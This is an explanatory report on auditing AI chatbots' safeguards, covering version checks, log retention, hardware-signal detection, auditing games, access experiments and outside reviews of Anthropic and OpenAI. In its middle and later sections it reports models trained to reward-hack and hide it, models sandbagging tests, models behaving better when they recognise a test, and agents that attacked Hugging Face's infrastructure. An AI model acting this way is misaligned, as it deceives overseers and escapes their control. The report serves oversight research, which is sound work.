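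Without access to the servers, an auditor can send the same prompts to the tested system and the public product, then compare the answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers will differ even if the systems are identical. The auditor therefore has to compare rates. If the tested system refused 50 of 1,000 borderline requests and the product refused 80, the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

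Test prompts are a poor way to detect a version that only some users get. If a company randomly sends 1% of requests to an experimental model, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 test prompts will reach it. The test accounts should also look like ordinary ones, to make it harder for the company to recognize the tests and handle them differently, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests.

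Stored conversations allow a stronger check of which version wrote each response. The auditor picks a random sample from the log, loads the archived version recorded for each response, and calculates the probability that version assigns to the response's text. Under the same prompt and settings, a model normally assigns much higher probability to its own writing than a different model would. If the probabilities are far too low for conversations from one product, that product was probably running a different model or version, or the stored settings are wrong. A small update to the model may not be detectable from one response, but the evidence adds up over thousands. The company has to keep its old models for this check, as it does for repeating red-team attacks.

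### Keeping evidence without keeping every conversation

Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets. The longer a company keeps these conversations, the more thieves, curious employees and litigants can find, and some business customers insist that the company store nothing. But an auditor can find out whether a safeguard's decision was right only by reading the conversation.

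Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers whose data it previously did not keep. It argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests. A hacking campaign may consist of steps that each look harmless, and the company has caught attackers using stolen accounts this way. The site ai.rud.is calls this a standard security argument but predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave.

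Keeping conversations for 30 days is long enough to catch a campaign in progress but too short to investigate an old fault. Anthropic could review eleven months of its contractors' conversations because it still had them. If the same gap had affected customers' traffic under a 30-day limit, the company could have read only the last month, about 9% of the period.

A company can get most of the benefit of longer retention by keeping different records for different lengths of time. It could delete conversation text after 30 days and keep the safeguard decisions for several years, with pseudonyms in place of account names. Each month, reviewers would label a random sample of conversations before the text is deleted and store their verdicts. A year later, an auditor could check coverage from the decisions and estimate recall from the verdicts, but nobody could regrade the deleted conversations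 under a new policy. To allow some regrading, the company could keep a much smaller sample of the text, with identifying details removed and access restricted. Legal duties to keep or delete particular records may override parts of this plan.

Software can also read the conversations and show people only summaries, which is roughly how Anthropic's Clio works. A model summarises each conversation without private details, then the system groups similar summaries and describes each group. Clio drops groups with too few users, so that an analyst can't identify anyone from an unusual topic. Analysts can then notice patterns that nobody has written a classifier for, such as a network of accounts producing similar spam.

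The same protection makes Clio poor at measuring rare harms. If the minimum were 100 users and 40 people received advice on a particular poison, the group would disappear from the results or merge into a larger one about chemistry. An auditor also can't tell from a group's description whether the model helped or refused, unless the summaries include this and are accurate. Summaries are therefore better for choosing which conversations to sample than for replacing the sample. A trusted reader still has to compare some summaries with the original conversations.

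### Auditing from hardware signals

RouteScan, a research proposal, would let a regulator look for harmful requests without seeing any text. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many smaller networks called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The amount of work each expert does varies with the prompt. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *ROUTESCAN* that this pattern is visible in the activity of the graphics chips that run the model.

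The provider records how many processing threads each expert uses while the model reads the prompt. RouteScan converts these counts into each expert's share of its layer's work. It also measures how concentrated the work is by calculating the effective number of experts, which is eight if eight experts share the work equally and close to two if nearly all of it goes to two of them. It then selects the features that best separate harmful from harmless prompts across several kinds of harm and combines them into a risk score with a linear formula.

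In one early test, the researchers replaced only the harmful expressions in harmful prompts, so that each prompt and its harmless version had the same sentence structure. The signals still separated the two fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.892. The full evaluation used four open models, four collections of harmful prompts and three types of jailbreak. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RouteScan scored above 0.91 on kinds of harm absent from its training data, and above 0.95 on new types of jailbreak.

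These figures make the detector sound more useful than it would be in practice, because harmful prompts are rare. AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms at a particular threshold, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.91, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would then catch about a third of the harmful ones. With 16,000 harmful prompts among 10 million, the regulator would get about 5,300 correct flags and 100,000 false ones, so about one flag in 20 would be right. At an AUROC of 0.95, the same threshold rule would catch half of the harmful prompts, and about one flag in 13 would be right.

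A company with that many false alarms could have people or a better classifier read the flagged conversations, but RouteScan's regulator can't, because the system is designed to hide the text. The score also covers only the request, since RouteScan collects its signals before the model writes anything. A request the model refused therefore looks the same as one it answered in full, and the violation rate stays unknown.

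The design protects privacy only partly. In the researchers' tests, attackers couldn't reliably reconstruct full prompts or exact sensitive details from the signals, but some general information about the input remained. The design also assumes that the provider cooperates and reports its signals honestly, so a provider could hide a product by leaving out the chips that run it.

The hardware signals may be more useful to an auditor for counting requests. A request uses the chips even if someone has switched off a classifier or its log. If the chips processed 400,000 prompts from a platform in one day and the safeguard log contains no decisions for that platform that day, the auditor can tell something is wrong without knowing what the prompts were about.

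## Experiments on how much access auditors need

An auditor can count requests from chip activity only if the company lets someone measure it. Auditors also need the company's permission to see logs, archived models and red-team records, and outsiders often get much less access, such as an account for sending prompts. Researchers have argued about how much this limits audits, and since 2025 they have run experiments to measure the effect.

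### The argument that queries are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A company that knows the test prompts can fix the answers to those prompts alone. The auditor also can't examine an input or output filter separately from the model.

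The paper argues for "white-box" access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to everything around it. The second term covers both records and decisions, so the argument is easier to assess in three parts: access to the model, to the records and to the decisions.

Model internals include the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. With access to them, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, and can train the model further to see whether it still has harmful abilities that it normally refuses to use. Internals could also provide evidence that a failure won't happen. If an auditor wants to show that a model doesn't pander to users' politics, queries can only supply examples in which it doesn't. It would be much stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal.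 Few claims about harmful outputs can be supported this way, though. A model should respond differently to a nurse and to a person in crisis, for example, so its activations ought to distinguish them.

An auditor who has the company's internal test results can concentrate on what the company didn't test. Access to training data can help the auditor find the source of a problem. Researchers who inspected widely used datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that earlier users had overlooked.

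An auditor reviewing the development process examines what the company decided and why, including any shortcuts and its response to bad test results. To judge a fix, for example, the auditor would want the old and new versions of the model and the examples used to train the new one. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they know someone will examine their decisions.

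The paper reviews other research and doesn't compare auditors who had different access. Its argument for access to model internals also draws partly on image models, where attacks that use internals clearly work best. For language models, the paper acknowledges that some of the most effective attacks are written by people or with their guidance. The argument for access to documents and process seems stronger for harmful outputs, because an auditor can't learn what a company did about last year's findings by prompting its model.

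### Auditing games with a planted problem

One way to test auditors is to plant a problem in a model and see who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its responses were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had access that included the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API.

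This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

AI agents can replay a game from scratch, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A search of the training data and interpretability tools, which translate activations into concepts a person can read, were key to winning. However, Anthropic developed the agent on the same game, so the rates may not apply to other models.

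AuditBench is a much broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or inventing citations. The researchers trained the models in four different ways, partly to make some of them better at concealing the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses per investigation.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone. The best three tools raised this to 52–58%, and all three were black-box tools that used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on models with stronger training against confession.

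These results don't show that a chat window is enough. The three best tools need control over the raw format of the text the model receives, which a consumer app doesn't offer. The agent also had no training data to search, though such searches had been important to success in the earlier game. And it often used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in two thirds of the investigations that offered one of the black-box tools, the agent never tried it. A more skilled auditor might get more from the model's internals.

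Deeper access was also not enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Auditors looking for models that deliberately underperformed on tests classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models themselves.

### Varying access, data and computing power together

Auditing games usually treat access as the only scarce resource. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied data and compute as well as access. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer one audit question from information about a model. Access meant the kind of information the probe received. At the lowest level, it received only the model's output. Higher levels added the probabilities behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest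 the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the size of the probe.

The researchers trained probes 64 times for each combination of the three resources and measured their performance. They then drew curves connecting combinations that gave equal performance, like contour lines on a map. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

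They applied the method to three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. In the second, it had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The table gives detection results as AUROC, the measure used in the RouteScan tests, where 0.5 is chance.

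| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data or a larger probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with more queries, if the probe was large enough, and by 0.02 to 0.10 with a larger probe |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Little gain beyond 100 queries per model; probe size rarely mattered |
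| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first visible hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

Data and compute therefore mattered more than access for the fairness estimates. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can calculate it from the outputs alone. Access mattered most for manipulated answers. A probe given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had.

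In lie detection, additional access to a model can bring diminishing returns. Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. More data made up for much, but not all, of the missing access. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The access needed also varied between models. From the reply text alone, probes reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral.

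The most worrying result for auditors is that the probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More access or data sometimes made performance on new kinds worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to their training examples.

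The contour charts also overstate how well every combination of resources performs, because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. But Goyal and colleagues point out that a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so their results don't set a limit on what auditors can do.

### Which findings carry over to harmful outputs

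None of these three tasks, and none of the auditing games, is about preventing harmful outputs. The two classifier tasks used tiny networks with five input features. Whether a result carries over to audits of deployed language models depends on why it occurred.

The fairness result probably carries over to violation rates. A violation rate is also an average over outputs, so more graded responses make it more precise whether or not the auditor can see inside the model. If the true rate is 2%, going from 1,000 to 10,000 graded responses reduces the margin of error from about 0.9 percentage points to 0.3. To measure violation rates, an auditor offered a choice between access to hidden layers and ten times as many queries should take the queries, as long as there is money to grade them. More queries won't correct grader error, though, which had no equivalent in the fairness experiment.

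The manipulation result only partly applies to audits of deployed models. It supports the view that outputs alone are weak evidence when a company wants to deceive the auditor. But a company is unlikely to cheat by returning a model's answer to a different question. It could more easily give the auditor a better-guarded version than the public gets, as in the Volkswagen problem. Inspecting the hidden layers would not reveal the switch, because that version would have produced its own answers and its hidden layers would match them. To catch this, the auditor has to check that the tested system is the one users reach.

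In the lie detection task, the failure on new kinds of lies seems more important than the exact value of each layer. A company might offer an auditor a detector that uses activations to find harmful responses. If the detector was trained on examples about fraud and weapons, its accuracy on those subjects would be poor evidence of its accuracy on self-harm. The auditor would need labelled examples of each kind of harm before relying on it.

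The auditing games test whether auditors can find a secret without knowing what to look for. A trained reader can recognize most harmful outputs, but obtaining a representative sample is difficult. The games are more relevant to a model that behaves well except in some rare, unforeseen situation.

These experiments did not test whether auditors would notice that a filter was off in one product, or that a company had recorded a fix it never made. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and deployment logs. A useful version would plant such faults in a working chatbot with several safeguards. Some audit teams could only query the chatbot, while others would also get logs or a version without filters. This would probably teach auditors of harmful outputs more than another comparison of hidden layers.

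### Why companies resist, and what they could do instead

Companies' objections are partly about trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how between them. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated.

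Security is a stronger objection. An auditor who tests a filter thoroughly will learn how to get past it, and a leak of those results would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a model that has no refusal training. User privacy is also a problem, mainly for logs and conversations, since an auditor can inspect a model's weights without reading anyone's chats. Companies also need staff to supervise the work, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

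These are reasons to control access, but they don't justify refusing it altogether. Ordinary customers can already learn some of a model's secrets through its API, so the relevant risk is the extra risk from giving an auditor access. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets, because rivals regularly recruit them. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements, and the law can require them to avoid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors in the US.

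With on-site review, the auditor works on the company's premises and equipment. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the US government's statistical research centres as a precedent for working with private records. Approved researchers enter without electronic devices, write their analysis on a secure computer and leave without the results. A staff member then reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the answer.

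OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, wants to let auditors do this remotely. The AI company gives the auditor a fake log with the same structure as the real one. The auditor writes code against the fake log, the company approves the code, and the software runs it on the real log and returns only the answer. This works well for counts, such as the number of messages that no classifier checked. It works less well for deciding whether a conversation was harmful, because someone still has to read the conversation or trust a model to grade it. The company can also reject questions it doesn't like, so the audit contract should limit the grounds for refusal and require the auditor to report any refusals.

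A secure enclave protects both sides' material. It is a chip with a private key that nobody knows, and it can calculate a hash of the software it is running. The company encrypts its model and the evaluator encrypts the test prompts, so that only the chip can decrypt them. Both check the hash before sending anything, and the software releases only the results they agreed on. The company never sees the prompts, so it can't train on them.

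Pilots of such methods have been small so far. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Falcon, Wagh and colleagues) describes a small test that OpenMined ran on cloud infrastructure with staff from AISI and Anthropic, and calls the practical feasibility of such methods unproven. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, MLCommons and Miles Brundage's audit institute to test one Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. OpenMined, a nonprofit, also claims a first for its own software in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. NIST plans to use the same software in evaluations that will inform voluntary standards.

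These projects make it more plausible that a company can run secret prompts on a secret model. Auditing a month of production records would go beyond this. An enclave can't show whether the company loaded the whole log, or whether the loaded model is the one users reach, so the auditor would still have to compare the data with hashes and traffic counts from elsewhere. Enclaves also require every party to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues expect that privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

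Staged access means starting with limited access and adding more when the risk or early findings justify it. Charnock and colleagues define three levels. The lowest combines queries with minimal information and may be enough for a minor update. The middle level, for a model with much greater capabilities, adds access to some internals and substantial information. The highest gives access to full internals and comprehensive information, for instance when a release decision depends on the evaluation. Temporary accounts, and a rule that evaluators see only what their task requires, can reduce the risk at each level.

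The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they combine resources that an audit of harmful outputs should separate. For example, the taxonomy puts red-team transcripts and full internal test reports in the same top tier of disclosure as details of how the company assembled its training data. An auditor of a self-harm policy would want the transcripts from the start but might never need the model's activations. Negotiating access to the model separately from access to records would be better.

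### Matching access to the claim

The table lists typical claims and the least access an auditor would need to check each one meaningfully. In every case the auditor also needs the written policy.

| Claim | Access needed | Why less isn't enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product rarely gives harmful answers to a stated kind of request | Queries to the public product | |
| The product rarely refuses allowed requests | Queries to the public product | |
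| An expert needs at least 50 hours to defeat the safeguards | Queries over a long period, from accounts the company won't ban | A short test can't support a claim about 50 hours |
| The classifier checks every message | Logs with traffic counts for each product | Queries reach only the routes the auditor knows about |
| Harmful outputs are rare in real use | A random sample of real conversations | Test prompts differ from what users send |
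| The company fixes serious failures | The red-team dataset and archived model versions | An attack that fails today may also have failed most of the time before the fix |
| The model refuses even if the filters fail | A version with the filters off | A block by a filter hides what the model would have done |
| The model couldn't help with a weapon even without safeguards | A version without refusal training, and possibly permission to train it further | A refusal hides what the model knows |
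| The model has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour | Weights, activations and training data | The trigger may be an input nobody thinks of trying |

Queries are enough for the first three claims only if the auditor's accounts get the same system as everyone else's.

Auditors need to send the same requests to a product with its filters on and off, because the violation rate with filters on doesn't show how many harmful outputs the filters prevented. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 disallowed requests to a product and gets ten harmful outputs, a violation rate of 0.1%. The model might have answered only those ten while the filters blocked nothing, or it might be that the model would have answered 1,000 and the filters stopped 990. If someone later switches the filters off in one product by mistake, the violation rate there stays at 0.1% in the first case and rises to 10% in the second.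 Logs of the filters' decisions don't fully distinguish the two cases, because a filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model leaves no response to examine.

Auditors don't need access to a model's internals to test a version without refusal training or to turn filters off. Charnock and colleagues classify both as black-box access because the evaluator still sees only inputs and outputs. A company that refuses to share its weights can therefore still provide both, preferably through temporary accounts that record everything the auditor does.

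Few of these claims require access to the model's internals. Even for hidden triggers, the auditing games suggest that an auditor who has this access and finds nothing can draw only a weak conclusion. An auditor with a limited budget should usually ask for the records, the archived versions and a version without filters before asking for the weights. This order would change if the company planned to release the weights publicly, since anyone could then remove the filters and train away the refusals.

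## Company reports and the outside reviews made of them

People outside an AI company rarely get any of this access, so they have to rely on what the company publishes and on the few outsiders who have seen enough to check it.

### What companies publish

Anthropic releases a system card with each new model family and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report covers the dangers of the company's models and gives its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Anthropic also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is some evidence that the company has procedures for dealing with harmful outputs, but an auditor can't infer a violation rate from it.

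Outsiders can compare a published policy with its earlier versions, but they can't check test results or counts of banned accounts without the company's prompts and logs.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and what happens as a result. The index rewards disclosure but doesn't verify what is disclosed, so a company could earn points for publishing an incorrect violation rate.

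Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only the result of demanding criteria. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

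In these policies, many companies promise that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and an auditor could never show that a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. But their scores cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do, so a company would get no credit for an excellent audit team that its framework didn't mention. And because the frameworks are about catastrophes, even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a chatbot treats someone in distress.

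### Reproducing OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

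OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The table lists what an auditor would need to reproduce each figure.

| Published figure | What an auditor would need |
| --- | --- |
| 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | The definition of an explicit sign; the detection method and its error rates; the dates; a rule for people with several accounts or none |
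| 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania | The same, and clinicians to check a sample, since a strange belief may be part of a story |
| 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% signs of psychosis or mania | The total number of messages; whether the model's replies count; a random sample of messages that the detector passed |
| 91% and 77% of responses comply | The conversations; both model versions; the written standard; the grader's error rates on each version |
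| Clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when judging responses | Every clinician's verdict on every response |

When a harm is rare, false alarms could outnumber real cases. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 would raise two false alarms for every real case. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly. An auditor would ask whether the company had corrected the published shares for such errors.

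The two suicide figures also have different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of messages per person.

Agreement of 71–77% could be moderate or poor, depending on how often clinicians approve of a response. Agreement of 74% gives a kappa of about 0.48 if they approve of half the responses, but 0.19 if they approve of 80%. An auditor with the individual verdicts could calculate the actual kappa in minutes.

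These figures don't show how many people received a harmful answer. Multiplying the 1.2 million users by 9% wouldn't give that number, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, and a response can fall short of the company's standard without being dangerous. An auditor could estimate the number by choosing 1,000 of the 1.2 million users at random and having clinicians read one relevant week of conversations from each. If 30 of them had received a harmful answer, the estimate would be 36,000 people a week, give or take about 13,000. This would be a modest amount of work, but the clinicians would need a secure setting to read such private conversations.

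### Four reviews and their terms

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, has published unusually detailed accounts of the terms it works under. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examine Anthropic's written arguments. METR also worked inside OpenAI with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial of embedded evaluation.

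| Review | Time | Access | Company's rights over publication | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage report, Anthropic | 11 February to 4 March | Unredacted report, draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto; METR reworded one minor point | METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several steps weak |
| Automated research section, Anthropic | 6 March to 27 April | Supplementary document, survey questions, an internal review | Redaction and a general veto; neither used | Evidence inadequate, though METR accepted the conclusion |
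| Agents' behaviour, OpenAI | Six days on site, three people | About 1,300 transcripts, a record of the agents' messages, talks with nine researchers | Redaction of anything non-public | Preliminary answers to seven agreed questions |
| Internal monitoring, OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August, two people | Code, documentation and some technical staff, on company devices | Redaction, which the reviewers couldn't disclose; only a broad summary made public | Several new vulnerabilities; the reviewers didn't verify the fixes |

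All four concern how capable models are or what they might do against their developers' wishes. None measured how often a chatbot gives users harmful answers, but the terms would matter just as much in an audit that did.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's sabotage report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR agreed, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's main objections were that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

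Anthropic had scanned its training environments for features that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, which METR treated as a minor issue because staff had done a basic check of those by hand. In private correspondence, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its published experiments, which tested whether the model could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

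The review of the automated research section was harsher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

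Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It didn't contact those whose answers implied less risk. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also criticised the survey's title and wording, in which Anthropic told employees that it would use their answers to decide whether a higher safety level applied, and asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

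METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Auditors should also give separate verdicts on a company's claim and on the company's evidence for it. Suppose a company claims a violation rate below 0.1% because its model passed all 500 prompts in a test. That test supports only a rate below about 0.6%. An auditor with a large random sample of real conversations may still find that the claim is true. If the audit report gave only the verdict on the claim, the company could keep using the inadequate test, and its next claim might be wrong.

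METR wrote two versions of each review, one of the original document and one that accounted for Anthropic's revisions. In the sabotage review, the revisions resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. For the research section, METR (2026) recommends reading the original review. Publishing both versions lets readers see which problems the company corrected only after an outsider pointed them out.

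Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing either review. This is a serious weakness. Anthropic limited it by allowing METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact confidential details but not veto publication.

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it had no chance to question the rating that Anthropic later corrected because of the gap in its biology classifiers. Reviewing the written argument would probably not have revealed the gap anyway, since the report didn't cover the contractors' platforms.

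Outside review of these reports is also not automatic. Anthropic says its Risk Reports are subject to independent review, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request a review. But thezvi noted that the trust had not done so for the August report, in which Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap.

### Six days and seven questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on the questions for the August investigation: which models took part in the attack, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. They agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators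 also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

The original plan was for two days on site. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Selecting transcripts this way is risky because it misses any agent whose behaviour the company didn't think to search for. After the investigators pointed out the limits of their data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. To test whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors could check a safeguard log in the same way, by taking a random sample of delivered messages and looking for the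 matching entries.

The volume of material limited the investigation more than the number of visits did. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. The agents made mistakes that the investigators were slow to notice, and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR acknowledges that it couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

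METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. According to a statement at the front of the report, the redactions contained nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The reviewers in the monitoring trial had no such right to disclose redactions, so readers of their summary can't tell whether anything important is missing.

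OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, but any invited investigator would face the same pressures, which is one reason to want investigations that don't depend on an invitation.

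### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company too.

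On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says the work partly fulfills its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the four organizations' tasks.

| Evaluator | Announced task | Relevance to harmful outputs |
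| --- | --- | --- |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Observe training, talk to staff, and examine how models are built and deployed | Possibly substantial, since it includes deployment |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Little |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Analyse models' internals during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Indirect; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
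| METR, at OpenAI | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and assess whether the company's systems can recognise it | Little; the work concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, and in 2027 study how it uses them in release decisions | Probably the most of the four at OpenAI, if those tests include answers to ordinary users |

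*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of these first assessments as focusing on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". This emphasis is understandable after the summer's incidents. But none of the announced tasks measures how often ChatGPT gives harmful advice, or whether its self-harm classifier checks every message. A reader who hears that independent assessors are working inside OpenAI could easily assume that they are checking the chatbot.

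Evidence about internal agents doesn't transfer easily to the public product. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. Conversely, a model that never works against its developers could still give a suicidal teenager bad advice because its instructions were poor.

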